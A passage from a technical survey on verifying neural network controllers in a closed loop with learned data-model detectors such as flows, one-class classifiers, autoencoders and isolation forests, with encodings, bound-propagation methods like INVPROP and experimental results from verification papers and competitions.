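Second, the fraction q refers to the learned distribution, which may differ from the real one. The paper corrects for this by adjusting the radius on held-out data, much as one sets the threshold of an autoencoder. Even with a well-adjusted radius, the constraint limits only the norm. If the cart's recorded latent points all had a positive h₁, half of the accepted latent set would contain no data. From tests on handwritten digits, the paper concludes that the learned level sets probably include some points unlike the data.

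### One-class classifiers

Deep SVDD, the neural version of the enclosing ball, passes w through a network φ and measures the squared distance to a fixed centre o. The detector accepts w if

‖φ(w) − o‖² ≤ R².

For a ReLU network φ, this is one convex quadratic constraint on the outputs, and the linear enclosures for squared reconstruction error also apply. The query needs only one network, instead of an autoencoder's two, because there is no decoder.

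*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual measures that keep φ from sending every input to the centre: fixing the centre away from zero, using unbounded activation functions and leaving out the bias terms (the constants that a layer adds). But a ReLU network without bias terms maps (0, 0, 0) to zero whatever its weights are, so the score there is always ‖o‖². For the cart, this input means standing at p = 0 with the motor off, a very ordinary state. If R is smaller than ‖o‖, the detector rejects this state and its close neighbours, and the proof no longer covers part of the starting set. Shifting the inputs so that zero stands for something outside the log would avoid this.

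The same paper proves that a low training loss doesn't ensure a sensible ranking either. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian in three dimensions and each point w gets the score 1/(α‖w‖)² for some constant α. The average score is 1/α², so with α = 10 the loss is only 0.01. Yet points far from the data get lower scores than typical ones. A threshold that rejects the highest-scoring 1% of the data would remove the points closest to the mean and accept everything farther out. The proof omits the usual training penalty on large weights, and it shows only that such a solution exists, not that training finds it. Still, a low loss alone can't justify using the accepted set in a query.

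Flows with a constant determinant offer a way around both problems. Take a Gaussian base distribution centred on o with variance ½ in each component. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood is then

−log p(w) = ‖T(w) − o‖² − log κ.

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues point out that this is the Deep SVDD score plus a term that depends only on the weights. If training shrank all the data towards the centre, κ would approach zero and −log κ would grow without limit. Because κ is constant, points that are less probable under the learned density always lie farther from the centre. *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection* (2021) handles shrinking by dividing the flow's output by κ to the power 1/D, where D is the number of components, so that the resulting map preserves volume. For example, a map that doubles all three of the cart's coordinates has κ = 8, so this method would halve its output.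 The resulting detector is another flow with a constant determinant, so a verifier can use the same encoding.

An older method, the one-class support vector machine, leads to a very different constraint. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, use it to keep an optimizer within the data that its model has seen. The detector accepts w if

Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖w − w⁽ⁱ⁾‖²) ≥ ρ.

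The sum runs over the support vectors w⁽ⁱ⁾, the recorded points on or outside the learned boundary. Training fixes the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ, while the engineer chooses γ, which controls how quickly a point's influence fades with distance.

This kind of detector can represent gaps in the data. Suppose there are two support vectors on a line, at 0 and 4, each with weight ½, and that γ = 1 and ρ = 0.3. The sum is about 0.5 at either support vector but 0.018 halfway between them, so the detector rejects the middle of the gap.

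The drawback is that the constraint contains one exponential for each support vector. The training parameter ν is an upper limit on the fraction of recorded points that the detector treats as outliers and a lower limit on the fraction that become support vectors. With 10,000 recorded triples and ν = 0.01, the constraint therefore contains at least 100 exponentials at every step.

Schweidtmann and colleagues compare two ways of giving this constraint to a solver. The full-space version introduces a variable dᵢ for each squared distance and a variable kᵢ = exp(−γdᵢ) for each exponential, which adds at least 200 variables in the example. The reduced-space version substitutes these expressions into a single inequality in w, so the solver splits only the ranges of the original variables. Both versions require a solver for nonconvex, nonlinear problems.

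A linear solver could instead use an outer approximation. Since the weights are positive, overestimating any exponential can only enlarge the accepted set. Let M be the largest squared distance that can occur. Between 0 and M, the curve exp(−γd) lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, so the query can require

kᵢ ≤ 1 − (1 − exp(−γM)) · dᵢ/M.

Tangent planes bound the squared distance dᵢ from below. These constraints are linear and need no binary variables. But the approximation may be very loose, and tightening it by dividing the range of dᵢ into intervals requires binary variables.

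The isolation forest, another classical detector, uses no neurons at all. It consists of many trees that ask random questions about single variables, such as whether p is at most 0.4. An unusual point tends to end up alone after few questions, in a shallow leaf. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, turn this into mixed-integer linear constraints. Each leaf ℓ of a tree corresponds to a box, with a lower limit lᵢ,ℓ and an upper limit uᵢ,ℓ for every component of w. Give each leaf a binary variable y_ℓ and require, for every tree,

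Σ_ℓ y_ℓ = 1,
y_ℓ = 0 for every leaf of depth d or less,
Σ_ℓ lᵢ,ℓ · y_ℓ ≤ wᵢ ≤ Σ_ℓ uᵢ,ℓ · y_ℓ − ε.

The first line selects one leaf, the second excludes shallow leaves, and the third places w inside the selected leaf's box. The small constant ε keeps w away from the box's upper edges.

Two details that are harmless in optimization matter in a proof. The constant ε removes a thin slice from each box, and a trajectory could pass through a slice that the running detector accepts. Setting ε to zero restores these slices but includes a few extra boundary points. More seriously, Shi and colleagues require w to reach a deep leaf in every tree, whereas a standard isolation forest averages the depth over all trees. If the monitor on the cart used the average and the query used the stricter rule with the same limit, the query would leave out states that the monitor accepts. The average is also easy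 to encode. The sum of each y_ℓ times the depth of its leaf, taken over all N trees, must be at least N times the minimum average depth.

Shi and colleagues also formulate some simpler detectors. The convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every recorded point, is the easiest to encode. It requires w to be a weighted average of the recorded points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. These constraints are linear, but the hull includes every hole and gap in the data. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far w is from the mean of the data relative to their spread, and limiting it gives one convex quadratic constraint. A limit on the distance to the nearest recorded point follows holes and gaps closely, but their formulation uses a binary variable for every recorded point, or 10,000 at each step for the cart's log.

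### A detector beside the loop or a generator in front

In all of these encodings, the loop computes w and the detector checks it. A flow or a decoder can also serve as a generator. The solver then chooses a latent point h from a simple set, the generator G maps it to an input w = G(h), and w goes into the network under test. VeriFlow's verification pipeline works this way, using constraints on h to describe a density level set and passing the latent points that satisfy them through the flow and then through an image classifier.

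For a flow, both placements describe the same set, because the inputs that G produces from latent points with a norm of at most r are exactly those that T maps to such points. The constraint solver also receives the same equations, since h_b = w_b + m(w_a) holds whether h_b is computed from w_b or w_b from h_b.

Bound propagation does depend on the order. With a generator in front, it can start from the limits on h and work forwards. With a detector beside the loop, the limit on h applies to an output, and a purely forward method can't use it to narrow the range of w. But some bound-propagation tools don't support a sum-norm ball as the generator's starting set. The smallest box around that ball has six times its volume in three dimensions, and the ratio grows quickly as dimensions are added.

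In a closed loop, a generator is suited to producing the starting state x(0), because nothing else in the query determines it. One can train a two-dimensional flow on recorded pairs (p, v), let the solver choose a latent point, and use the flow's output at that point as x(0). The generator shouldn't also produce u(0), since the controller already computes it.

From step 1 on, f computes the state. A generator can't produce x(1) freely, because it must equal f(x(0), u(0)). The query would instead have to require that G(h) = (x(1), u(1)) for some permitted latent point h. If G is a flow, the only candidate for h is T(x(1), u(1)), so this requirement is the same as the detector's condition.

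A decoder with a shorter code cannot reach every state. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that the outputs of a generator network with fewer latent than data dimensions form a set of zero volume. With two latent numbers and three inputs, the cart's decoder can output only points on surfaces in three-dimensional space, and there is no particular reason for a state that f computes to lie exactly on one.

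The query usually becomes infeasible because the surface has zero volume and the loop can reach only some states. Zero volume alone wouldn't be enough. A starting state has two free numbers, p and v, and requiring (p, v, u) to lie on a surface adds one equation at each step. The first equation typically leaves a curve of starting states, the second leaves isolated points, and the third usually leaves none.

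The decoder from the earlier example shows this. It produces triples of the form (a, b, −a), so u must equal −p exactly. Suppose the controller is slightly different, with u = 0.01 − 0.9p, and the cart has so much friction that its next position is p + v and its next velocity is u. At step 0, the equality holds only for p = −0.1, where u = 0.1. At step 1, the position must again be −0.1, so the cart must have started with v = 0. But the motor has by then given it a velocity of 0.1, which puts it at p = 0 at step 2, where the controller outputs 0.01 and the equality fails. No trajectory passes all three checks, so the solver would vacuously prove that x(3) and all later states are safe.

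If the controller were u = −0.9p instead, only a cart standing still at p = 0 would pass every check, and that one case is enough to satisfy the basic test for vacuity.

The repair is to allow a tolerance. Instead of exact equality, require every component of w to be within τ of the decoder's output:

−τ ≤ wᵢ − Gᵢ(h) ≤ τ for every i, with h in a bounded set.

The tolerance τ thickens the surface into a layer with positive volume. For the controller u = 0.01 − 0.9p, the best choice of h leaves an error of |0.1p + 0.01|/2. With τ = 0.055 and limits on h wide enough to allow that choice, the query admits every position from −1.2 to 1, which includes the track up to the barrier. A decoder with a short code needs the same tolerance when it generates x(0), because otherwise the proof covers only a curve of starting states.

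The repaired condition is nearly the same as the autoencoder's, except that the solver, rather than the encoder, chooses the code. This suggests a smaller encoding for an autoencoder that scores by the maximum norm, one that leaves out the encoder and all its neurons. If the limits on h include the code E(w) of every accepted input w, the solver can choose that code, so the query admits everything that the autoencoder accepts. The admitted set is larger, which may cause more false alarms, but the verifier can check these against the full autoencoder and discard them.

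## How much the query grows and what solvers can do with it

How much a detector enlarges the query depends on the shapes of the networks. This example uses invented networks for the cart, so its figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The controller has two inputs, two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each and one output (2-16-16-1 for short), and the dynamics model is 3-32-32-2. These have 32 and 64 ReLUs, somewhat more than in the earlier count, so ten steps need 960. The table shows the effect of adding a detector at every step.

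| Detector | ReLUs added per step | Total for ten steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 960 | – |
| One-class classifier with 16 hidden ReLUs | 16 | 1,120 | 17% |
| Autoencoder 3-16-2-16-3 with a linear bottleneck | 32 | 1,280 | 33% |
| The decoder of that autoencoder alone | 16 | 1,120 | 17% |
| Flow with four additive couplings of 16 hidden units | 64 | 1,600 | 67% |

A detector makes the query wider but hardly any deeper. The path from x(0) to x(10) has 40 ReLU layers, four per step, and the detectors branch off from it. The loop uses the score only in the comparison with τ, so if bound propagation overestimates the score at step 3, the error does not carry over to later steps, whereas an overestimate of the state at step 3 widens every later range.

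### Unstable neurons

The number of neurons predicts solving time poorly, because only unstable neurons force the solver to consider two cases. A program called ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks of the field's annual contest.

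Their results also show that network size can matter little. PyRAT, the tool that came third, proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. On a network with 275 parameters, it proved none of the 68 properties that hold. The time limits explain part of the difference, since each of the classifier's instances had about 20 minutes and each of the small network's had about 27 seconds. But the small network's queries also cover large regions of the state space, where many neurons can take either sign.

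That small network resembles a neural closed loop with a detector more closely than anything else in the contest. It combines a controller, a ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor's dynamics, and a learned function V that should decrease along every trajectory. Each query covers only the states where V lies between two given values, which is a condition on a learned function's output, like a detector's threshold. The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, settled all 80 instances. But the benchmark tests stability over a single step of the dynamics, so it doesn't show what happens when ranges widen over ten steps.

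An acceptance condition can also make a small query very hard. In the contest's SAT ReLU benchmark, each network has one hidden layer of at most 700 neurons and encodes a logic puzzle whose variables must be 0 or 1. A second output is positive whenever a variable takes any other value, and the query admits only inputs for which this output is at most 0. Half of the 100 puzzles have no solution. Five tools proved this for all 50, while NNV and n2v proved it for none. A detector trained on a cart's log is unlikely to make a query this hard, but the encoding does not rule it out.

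Adding a detector can also make neurons elsewhere stable. Suppose the earlier steps bound the velocity v between −3 and 3, and one neuron in f computes max(v + 2, 0). Its input lies between −1 and 5, so the neuron is unstable. A toy detector with the score |v| and a threshold of 1 is then added. If the solver uses this to narrow v to the range from −1 to 1, the neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, and the neuron is stable. But the detector also adds neurons. A ReLU network computes |v| as max(v, 0) + max(−v, 0), and both neurons remain unstable over the narrower range.

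A detector whose accepted set has curves or gaps must have some unstable neurons. If every neuron of an autoencoder is stable over a range of inputs, its output there is a single affine function. Under the maximum norm, the accepted part of that range is then convex, and six linear inequalities could describe it without a network.

Narrowing the ranges matters more as the horizon grows. In the earlier loop, where the next position is p + u and u = −p, treating the ranges of p and u separately gave an interval 1,024 units wide after ten steps. If the detector accepts only positions from −1 to 1, and the solver cuts the range to those limits before each step, the interval is never more than 4 units wide. Adding the detector makes the query larger, but could also make it easier to solve if the solver can make that cut.

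### Why ordinary bound propagation misses the constraint

Forward bound propagation can't use the detector's constraint to narrow the ranges it computes, because it works from the inputs towards the outputs and the detector's score is an output. In the toy example, it computes that |v| lies between 0 and 3. The threshold of 1 falls inside this range, so the detector may accept or reject, and the method passes the full range of v on to f as if there were no detector.

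The constraint helps a forward method only when the lowest possible score in a region exceeds τ. The detector then rejects everything in the region, so the solver can discard the region. Splitting the region makes this more likely. For instance, on the piece where v lies between 1.5 and 3, the score is at least 1.5, which exceeds τ, so the solver can discard that piece.

In the cart's query, splitting takes fairly little compute because the only free numbers are the starting position and velocity, however long the horizon. But if the query allows for model error, so that each next state may differ from f's prediction by up to e, every step adds two free numbers, for a total of 22 over ten steps. Halving each range once then produces about 4.2 million pieces instead of 4.

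A mixed-integer solver uses the detector constraint, since it handles all the inequalities together. But the bounds L and U in its ReLU encoding usually come from a forward pass, so they are as loose as they would be without the detector. The solver could tighten them by solving a linear program for every neuron, but the computation soon becomes prohibitive.

### Carrying the constraint back

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduces INVPROP, a method that uses output constraints within bound propagation. It bounds the preimage of a set of outputs, meaning all the inputs that the network maps into that set. The accepted set is the preimage of the scores up to τ.

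The toy detector shows how it works. For any accepted v, the difference 1 − |v| is at least 0, so adding a nonnegative multiple of it can only increase a number:

v ≤ v + λ(1 − |v|) for every λ ≥ 0.

Bound propagation supplies straight lines below the score, one of which is |v| ≥ v. Substituting it gives

v ≤ (1 − λ)v + λ.

With v at most 3, the right-hand side is at most 3 for λ = 0 (the ordinary forward bound), 2 for λ = ½, and 1 for λ = 1 (the exact limit). By symmetry, v is at least −1.

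In general, the method looks for the smallest value of a linear expression a·w over all accepted w in some region W. For every λ ≥ 0,

min { a·w : w in W, s(w) ≤ τ } ≥ min { a·w + λ(s(w) − τ) : w in W }.

The problem on the right is to minimize a network's output plus a linear function of its input, with no output constraint. Ordinary bound propagation can handle this if we add a connection from the network's input to its output. INVPROP adjusts λ and the slopes of the straight lines by gradient ascent, and every value it uses along the way gives a valid bound.

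The bounds on the hidden neurons have to be tightened in the same way, over repeated passes. In a forward method, a neuron's bounds depend only on earlier layers. Once the output constraint is included, they also depend on later layers, so tightening one bound can tighten others in both directions. In the paper's ten-step control problem, repeated passes tightened the bounds in one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the final enclosure by four orders of magnitude.

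That control problem resembles the cart problem. A small network controls a plant that has a position and a velocity, and the task is to find the states that lead into an obstacle up to ten steps later. Merging ten steps gave a network of 21 layers. INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute an enclosure 1.46 times as large as the true set. The best earlier method took 43 seconds, and its enclosure was about 4,000 times too large. For a quadrotor with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds and the earlier method took 662, and INVPROP's enclosure was more than 250 times smaller. Both plants follow known linear equations, and the only output constraint describes the obstacle at the end.

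Kotha and colleagues also enclosed the set of inputs that a detector accepts, though without a closed loop. The detector was a classifier with outputs for two familiar classes and a third for unfamiliar inputs. It accepted an input if either familiar output exceeded the third. An exact mixed-integer solver took 1,562 seconds to find a convex enclosure, which was 1.47 times as large as the accepted set. INVPROP took 4 seconds, but its enclosure was 4.39 times as large as the set. Dividing the input space into quadrants and enclosing each part separately raised INVPROP's time to 12 seconds but cut the ratio to 1.14. This is lower than the exact solver's ratio because the accepted set isn't convex, so no single convex shape can fit it closely.

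Long horizons are a problem because the computation needed to tighten every layer's bounds grows with the square of the depth. Extending the cart's horizon from 10 steps to 20 would double the depth from 40 layers to 80 and roughly quadruple the computation. For a large object-detection network, the authors used the output constraint to tighten only the last two intermediate layers. α,β-CROWN then verified 54 of the 116 instances that weren't immediately easy, instead of 48.

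The solver could save computation in a similar way on a loop by using the detector at step t only to narrow x(t) and u(t), without tracing the consequences back to earlier steps. The amount of computation would then grow in proportion to the horizon. This is enough for the example with the 1,024-unit interval, but it doesn't use the fact that acceptance at step 7 also rules out some starting states.

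### Later methods

α,β-CROWN now includes INVPROP, and other tools use output constraints in different ways. CORA describes a range as a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by an unknown factor between −1 and 1. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) exploits the fact that the input's factors reappear in the description of the output, so that an inequality on the output also restricts the input. Take the score max(v, 0) with a threshold of 1 and v between −3 and 3. A common enclosure writes the score as v/2 plus an unknown amount between 0 and 1.5. Acceptance then implies that v/2 is at most 1, so v is at most 2. This is looser than the true limit of 1, but it takes almost no extra computation.

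*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) applies linear constraints throughout a branch-and-bound search. At each node it shrinks the box of inputs and then recomputes the bounds of the hidden neurons. One of its two procedures solves the problem for each constraint with a formula, which takes less computation than using a linear-programming solver.

Work on closed loops has concentrated on reasoning backwards from a target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable at step t, given that the state at step t + 1 lies in the target and the dynamics are accurate to within a bounded error. The same calculation would work with an enclosure of the accepted states as the target. *BernBRS* (2026) computes certified backward sets for networks with polynomial activations, including one that stands in for a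 physics simulator. The certificate covers only the network, and the paper checks the network's agreement with the simulator by experiment. A detector is meant to narrow the gap between the two, but the method doesn't include one.

*PREMAP* (2024) computes both outer and inner approximations of a preimage. Only an outer approximation can safely replace the detector in the query. But an inner approximation that contains the whole starting set proves that the detector accepts every starting state.

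Exact preimages are generally infeasible to compute. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They use random forests to find regions that very probably have the desired output and cover most of the preimage. If such regions replaced the detector, the proof would hold only with some probability, because a trajectory could pass through the part of the preimage they miss.

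### Several networks in one query

A query for the cart contains ten copies of each of three networks, and these copies share variables. Constraint solvers have long been able to represent such queries. Xie and colleagues built their 2022 prototype on an existing solver, Marabou, and encoded the network under test and the network describing its inputs as one set of constraints.

VNN-LIB 1.0, the standard file format that most verification tools read, assumes one network with one input and one output, so engineers had to merge their networks into a single file before verifying them. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file isn't the one that runs in deployment.

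Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, mark one as equal to another, and relate their inputs and outputs through arithmetic. The cart's query would have 30 declarations, 27 of them marked as copies, and 78 equalities to connect them. The format allows addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can express a squared reconstruction error. It has no exponentials, so the score of a one-class support vector machine would have to be encoded in the network file.

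Roy and colleagues expect large savings from sharing bounds between copies of f. But in a loop, each copy receives a different range of inputs, so bounds for one step may not hold at the next. A detector could help if one enclosure contains the whole accepted set, because the solver can then compute the bounds of f's neurons over that enclosure once and use them at every step.

Tools have begun to support the new format. In the 2026 contest, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both the old and new formats, and most tools could read most of the new files. PyRAT's developers added support for several networks in one query. Another four benchmarks existed only in the new format. Judging by their names, two of these compare networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. On the one that pairs networks of the same structure, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, PyRAT 40,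 Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. The other, on monotonicity, had a counterexample in every instance, so it doesn't show how well the tools prove monotonicity.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and five inputs. Three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. The best tools settled 152 of 180 instances, in about 30 seconds each, on image classifiers with 1,750 hidden neurons, which is more than any version of the cart's query has. By neuron count, the cart's query is within reach of these tools. But the query has 40 layers in sequence, and none of these benchmarks imposes a separate constraint at each of ten steps, as the query does.

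The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list eight of 13 tools with at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample, including one case for α,β-CROWN. An engineer can check a reported crash by running the loop from its starting state and scoring every step, though rounding may matter if a score is very close to the threshold. A claim that no crash exists is harder to check, and the organizers hope eventually to require machine-checkable proofs of such claims.

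Missing software may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant, and it came second.

### Cheaper designs

The query doesn't need a detector at every step. Without one at some steps, the query admits more trajectories, so a proof still covers every trajectory that the full set of detectors would accept. With the autoencoder at four of the ten steps, the cart's query has 1,088 neurons instead of 1,280. The monitor on the plant must still check every step, because f may be wrong at any step it skips.

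The verifier can also start without the detector constraints and add them as needed. Whenever the detector rejects a state in a counterexample, the verifier adds the constraint at that step and tries again. For the earlier one-variable system, the trajectory 0.9, 1.08, 1.296 would lead it to add the constraint at step 1. If the system is safe without these constraints, the first attempt succeeds and the detectors add no computation.

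Another option is to replace the detector in the query with an enclosure of its accepted set. The detector is the same at every step, so INVPROP would need to compute the enclosure only once. Each step would then add a few dozen linear inequalities and no ReLUs, plus a few binary variables if the enclosure has several pieces. Kotha and colleagues warn that in higher dimensions INVPROP works best for boxes. The cart's detector has only three inputs, but even there a box may be so loose that the solver returns more false alarms.

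A smaller detector also reduces the number of neurons in the query, but the monitor must then use it too, unless someone proves that it accepts everything the original accepts. That proof requires a separate verification query containing both detectors, but it covers only one step.

The simplest design checks the detector separately from the loop. A forward method computes a range for the state and control input at each step, and a separate query checks whether the detector's score can exceed τ anywhere in that range. For the cart's autoencoder, each of these ten queries has only 32 ReLUs. If the score cannot exceed τ at any step, the detector accepts every trajectory of the model, and a safety proof for the model excludes none of them. If a query finds that the score can exceed τ, the range may be too wide, or the loop may really leave the accepted set. With starting states up to 0.9, the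 one-variable system does leave it. The state can reach 1.08 after one step, so the test fails there. With starting states up to 0.19, the state is at most 0.98 at step 9, and the test succeeds.

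## Verification experiments with a learned data model in the query

Most experiments that include a learned data model in a verification query test one network on one input at a time. The data model is usually a generator in front of the network. A closed loop instead needs a detector beside the network, and Xie and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2022.

### More realistic counterexamples

In 2021, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues introduced DFV in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*. This method attaches the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) to the input of the network under test. A VAE is an autoencoder whose training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so points drawn from this distribution usually decode to plausible data. The solver then searches a box of codes instead of all possible images.

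The team used seven tools to compare searches with and without the decoder. Three were verifiers and four were falsifiers, which follow gradients towards a violation but can't prove that none exists. The network under test classified FashionMNIST images, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the team wrote 20 properties for it. One property required the network to rank sandal above shirt whenever it classified an image as a sneaker. Each tool ran five times on every property, with a limit of one hour per run.

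To score a counterexample, the team passed it 100 times through a second, larger VAE and averaged the structural similarity between the image and its reconstructions. The median score was below 0.1 for counterexamples found without the decoder and above 0.6 for those found with it. Counterexamples found without the decoder looked like noise or shapeless blocks, while many of those found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

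The improvement is large, but the score doesn't measure realism alone. Counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than the median real test image, probably because VAEs both produce blurry images and reconstruct them well. The scoring model and the decoder were both VAEs trained on the same data, so they may make the same errors. The experiment is convincing evidence that a decoder keeps the solver from returning noise, but weaker evidence that the counterexamples resemble real clothing.

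The choice of data model also affects whether a tool finds a violation. The falsifier PGD found one in 85 of its 100 runs without the decoder and in 71 with it. The team then ran PGD with 90 other decoders. Among those with eight latent dimensions, the median similarity rose from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.68 with two and 0.79 with four, but the deeper decoders yielded fewer counterexamples. With one of these decoders, widening the box of codes from a radius of 0.25 to 1.25 raised the number of counterexamples from 25 to 95. The radius works like a detector's threshold, in that a larger accepted set contains more of the same network's mistakes.

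A test on DroNet, a network with over 475,000 neurons that steers a drone from camera images, shows the same dependence. The ten properties tested limit how sharply the drone may turn at a given predicted probability of collision. Without a data model, PGD violated all ten in all five runs. With a VAE decoder, it found 28 violations of six properties. It found nine violations of two properties with the generator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The other eight properties may still be violated, because a falsifier can miss violations. The test left out the verifiers, which did not scale to networks of this size.

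Xie and colleagues saw a similar change when they placed an autoencoder beside the network. They checked whether a handwritten-digit classifier is always confident in its answer. Without the autoencoder, the solver's counterexamples were often random noise, and the team couldn't find one that looked close to the data. With it, the counterexamples were more recognizable, but the paper shows only two of them and gives no similarity scores, so it illustrates the change without measuring it.

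Restricting the search doesn't always prevent unrealistic counterexamples. In an earlier version of the VeriFlow paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return extreme points of the permitted latent set, which often decode to images unlike the data. This happened even when the set was supposed to contain only the most typical 1% of images.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces explains why. The images had 10 × 10 pixels, so the flow had 100 latent coordinates. Under a Laplace base distribution, each coordinate has an average absolute value of 1, and the absolute values typically add up to about 100. The most typical 1% are the points where this sum is below about 78, including points where one coordinate is almost 78 and all the others are 0. The probability of a single coordinate getting that far is about 10⁻³⁴, so nothing like these points appeared in training.

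The team reduced the problem by switching to a base distribution whose norm stays small in any number of dimensions. The cart's flow would have only three latent coordinates, and its 99% set would extend to 8.41 along each axis. A given coordinate gets that far about once in 4,500 draws, which is still unusual, but a log of 10,000 triples would probably contain a few such points.

### Proofs and refutations

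With the decoder, the verifier nnenum proved the property in 25 of its 100 runs on the clothing classifier. There were only 20 properties, so some of the 25 proofs are repeats. Without the decoder, no verifier proved any property. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because nnenum stopped with a floating-point error on many properties of the original network. But the falsifiers found violations of most of the original network's properties, so those could not have been proved anyway.

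Toledo and colleagues had to use a very small decoder, with two latent dimensions and 24 hidden neurons, so that all three verifiers could run. A decoder for images normally ends with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Only one of the three verifiers supported it, so the team replaced it with a ramp made of two ReLUs:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − 0.25x)).

The ramp is 0 for x ≤ −2, rises linearly, and is 1 for x ≥ 2. With 784 pixels, the ramps add 1,568 ReLUs, about 65 times as many as the hidden layer has. A decoder for the cart would avoid most of this because it has only three outputs, which can stay linear.

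Adding the decoder had little effect on how long the tools took to find counterexamples. Three quarters of each falsifier's counterexamples took under 1.5 seconds, while the verifiers' third-quartile times were as high as 1,444.5 seconds. The paper doesn't give separate times for the 25 proofs.

Xie and colleagues call the added networks specification networks, because each one represents a condition that nobody can write as a formula, such as "this image shows a stop sign". They used their Marabou-based prototype to test three kinds of property on handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign.

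| Property | Hidden neurons, digits (tested + added) | Hidden neurons, signs (tested + added) | Result for digits | Result for signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a recognizer detects class c, the tested network outputs c | 30 + 30 | 36 + 15 | Counterexamples, one timeout | All proved |
| If an autoencoder accepts the image and the tested network outputs c, its confidence exceeds a limit | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
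| Two networks give the same outputs to within a tolerance | 60 + 60 | 105 + 105 | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

Of the published properties, the autoencoder property is the closest to a detector in a loop. Its acceptance condition limits the reconstruction error of every pixel. The property accounted for 2,000 of the 2,200 tasks, because the team combined ten thresholds with 20 confidence limits. The solver found a counterexample every time. All but one of the 2,200 tasks finished within the 1,800-second limit on a modest processor with 8 GB of memory. The paper reports runtimes only in a plot of accumulated averages.

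These results show that a complete solver can handle an autoencoder's acceptance condition. They also show that this property is not vacuous, since every counterexample is an input that the autoencoder accepts. But the experiments include no proof that depends on an autoencoder, and a proof has to exclude every violation, whereas a solver can refute a property by finding one. The team did not train the networks to satisfy the properties, so the refutations are little evidence of how hard such a proof would be.

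The proofs for traffic signs warrant more caution. According to them, the tested network agrees with the recognizer on every possible 16 × 16 image, including noise, in which the recognizer detects the sign. This would be surprising for two separately trained networks, and the same kind of property failed on the digits. Xie and colleagues suspect that low image resolution is responsible. Another possible explanation is that the recognizers accept no image within the permitted range, which would make the proofs vacuous. The paper reports no test for this, although one extra query per recognizer would be enough.

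In the AAAI-26 version of the VeriFlow paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues tried to replace many small proofs with one large one. The usual robustness query takes a single test image and asks whether the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of it. Their global query asks this about every image in a density level set of the flow at once. It contains the flow and two copies of the classifier, one for the typical image and one for its altered version. If the set holds a fraction q of the data, one proof covers that fraction of the test images as well as all the other images in the set. (The description of the experiment gives this fraction as 1 − q, but the paper's own definition makes it q.)

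The team trained the flow on images of the digit zero and used a small two-layer classifier. For ε = 0.001, Marabou proved the global property in 3.7 seconds. Proving robustness for each image separately took roughly 0.02 seconds per image, so it took longer than the global proof after about 170 images with Marabou and 160 with α,β-CROWN. For ε = 0.1, where the classifier isn't robust, checking images separately took longer than the global query after about 23 images with Marabou and seven with α,β-CROWN.

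However, the global query covered less than 1% of the intended set. Marabou behaved erratically when the team combined several networks, so they restricted the images to a small box in the middle of the high-density region. The single-image queries used samples from the same box, so the comparison is consistent, but the team notes that the times may be optimistic.

Results in the earlier version of the paper suggest that the full set would take much longer. In that version, Abu Zaid and colleagues used smaller images and joined each flow and classifier into one network. When they increased the classifier's depth from one layer to 15, the time grew only linearly, both for Marabou and for ERAN, a tool based on bound propagation. When they enlarged the latent region instead, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that ERAN settled within 20 milliseconds. They conjecture that Marabou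 starts by propagating bounds, which nearly solves the problem for a small region but leaves much more work for a large one.

### The cost of a better data model

*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) has the clearest measurements of how the data model's size affects a proof. They tested a classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs that predicts a person's gender from a 64 × 64 photograph. For each query, they encoded two images that differ by a flip of the head and drew a straight line between the codes. The solver had to determine whether the classifier gives the same answer all along that line.

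They ran 100 such queries with each of three decoders in front of the classifier. They also tried an approach that needs no decoder in the query. The table uses the FID score, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones. Lower scores are better.

| Data model | Activations in the query | FID | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
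| Small decoder | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
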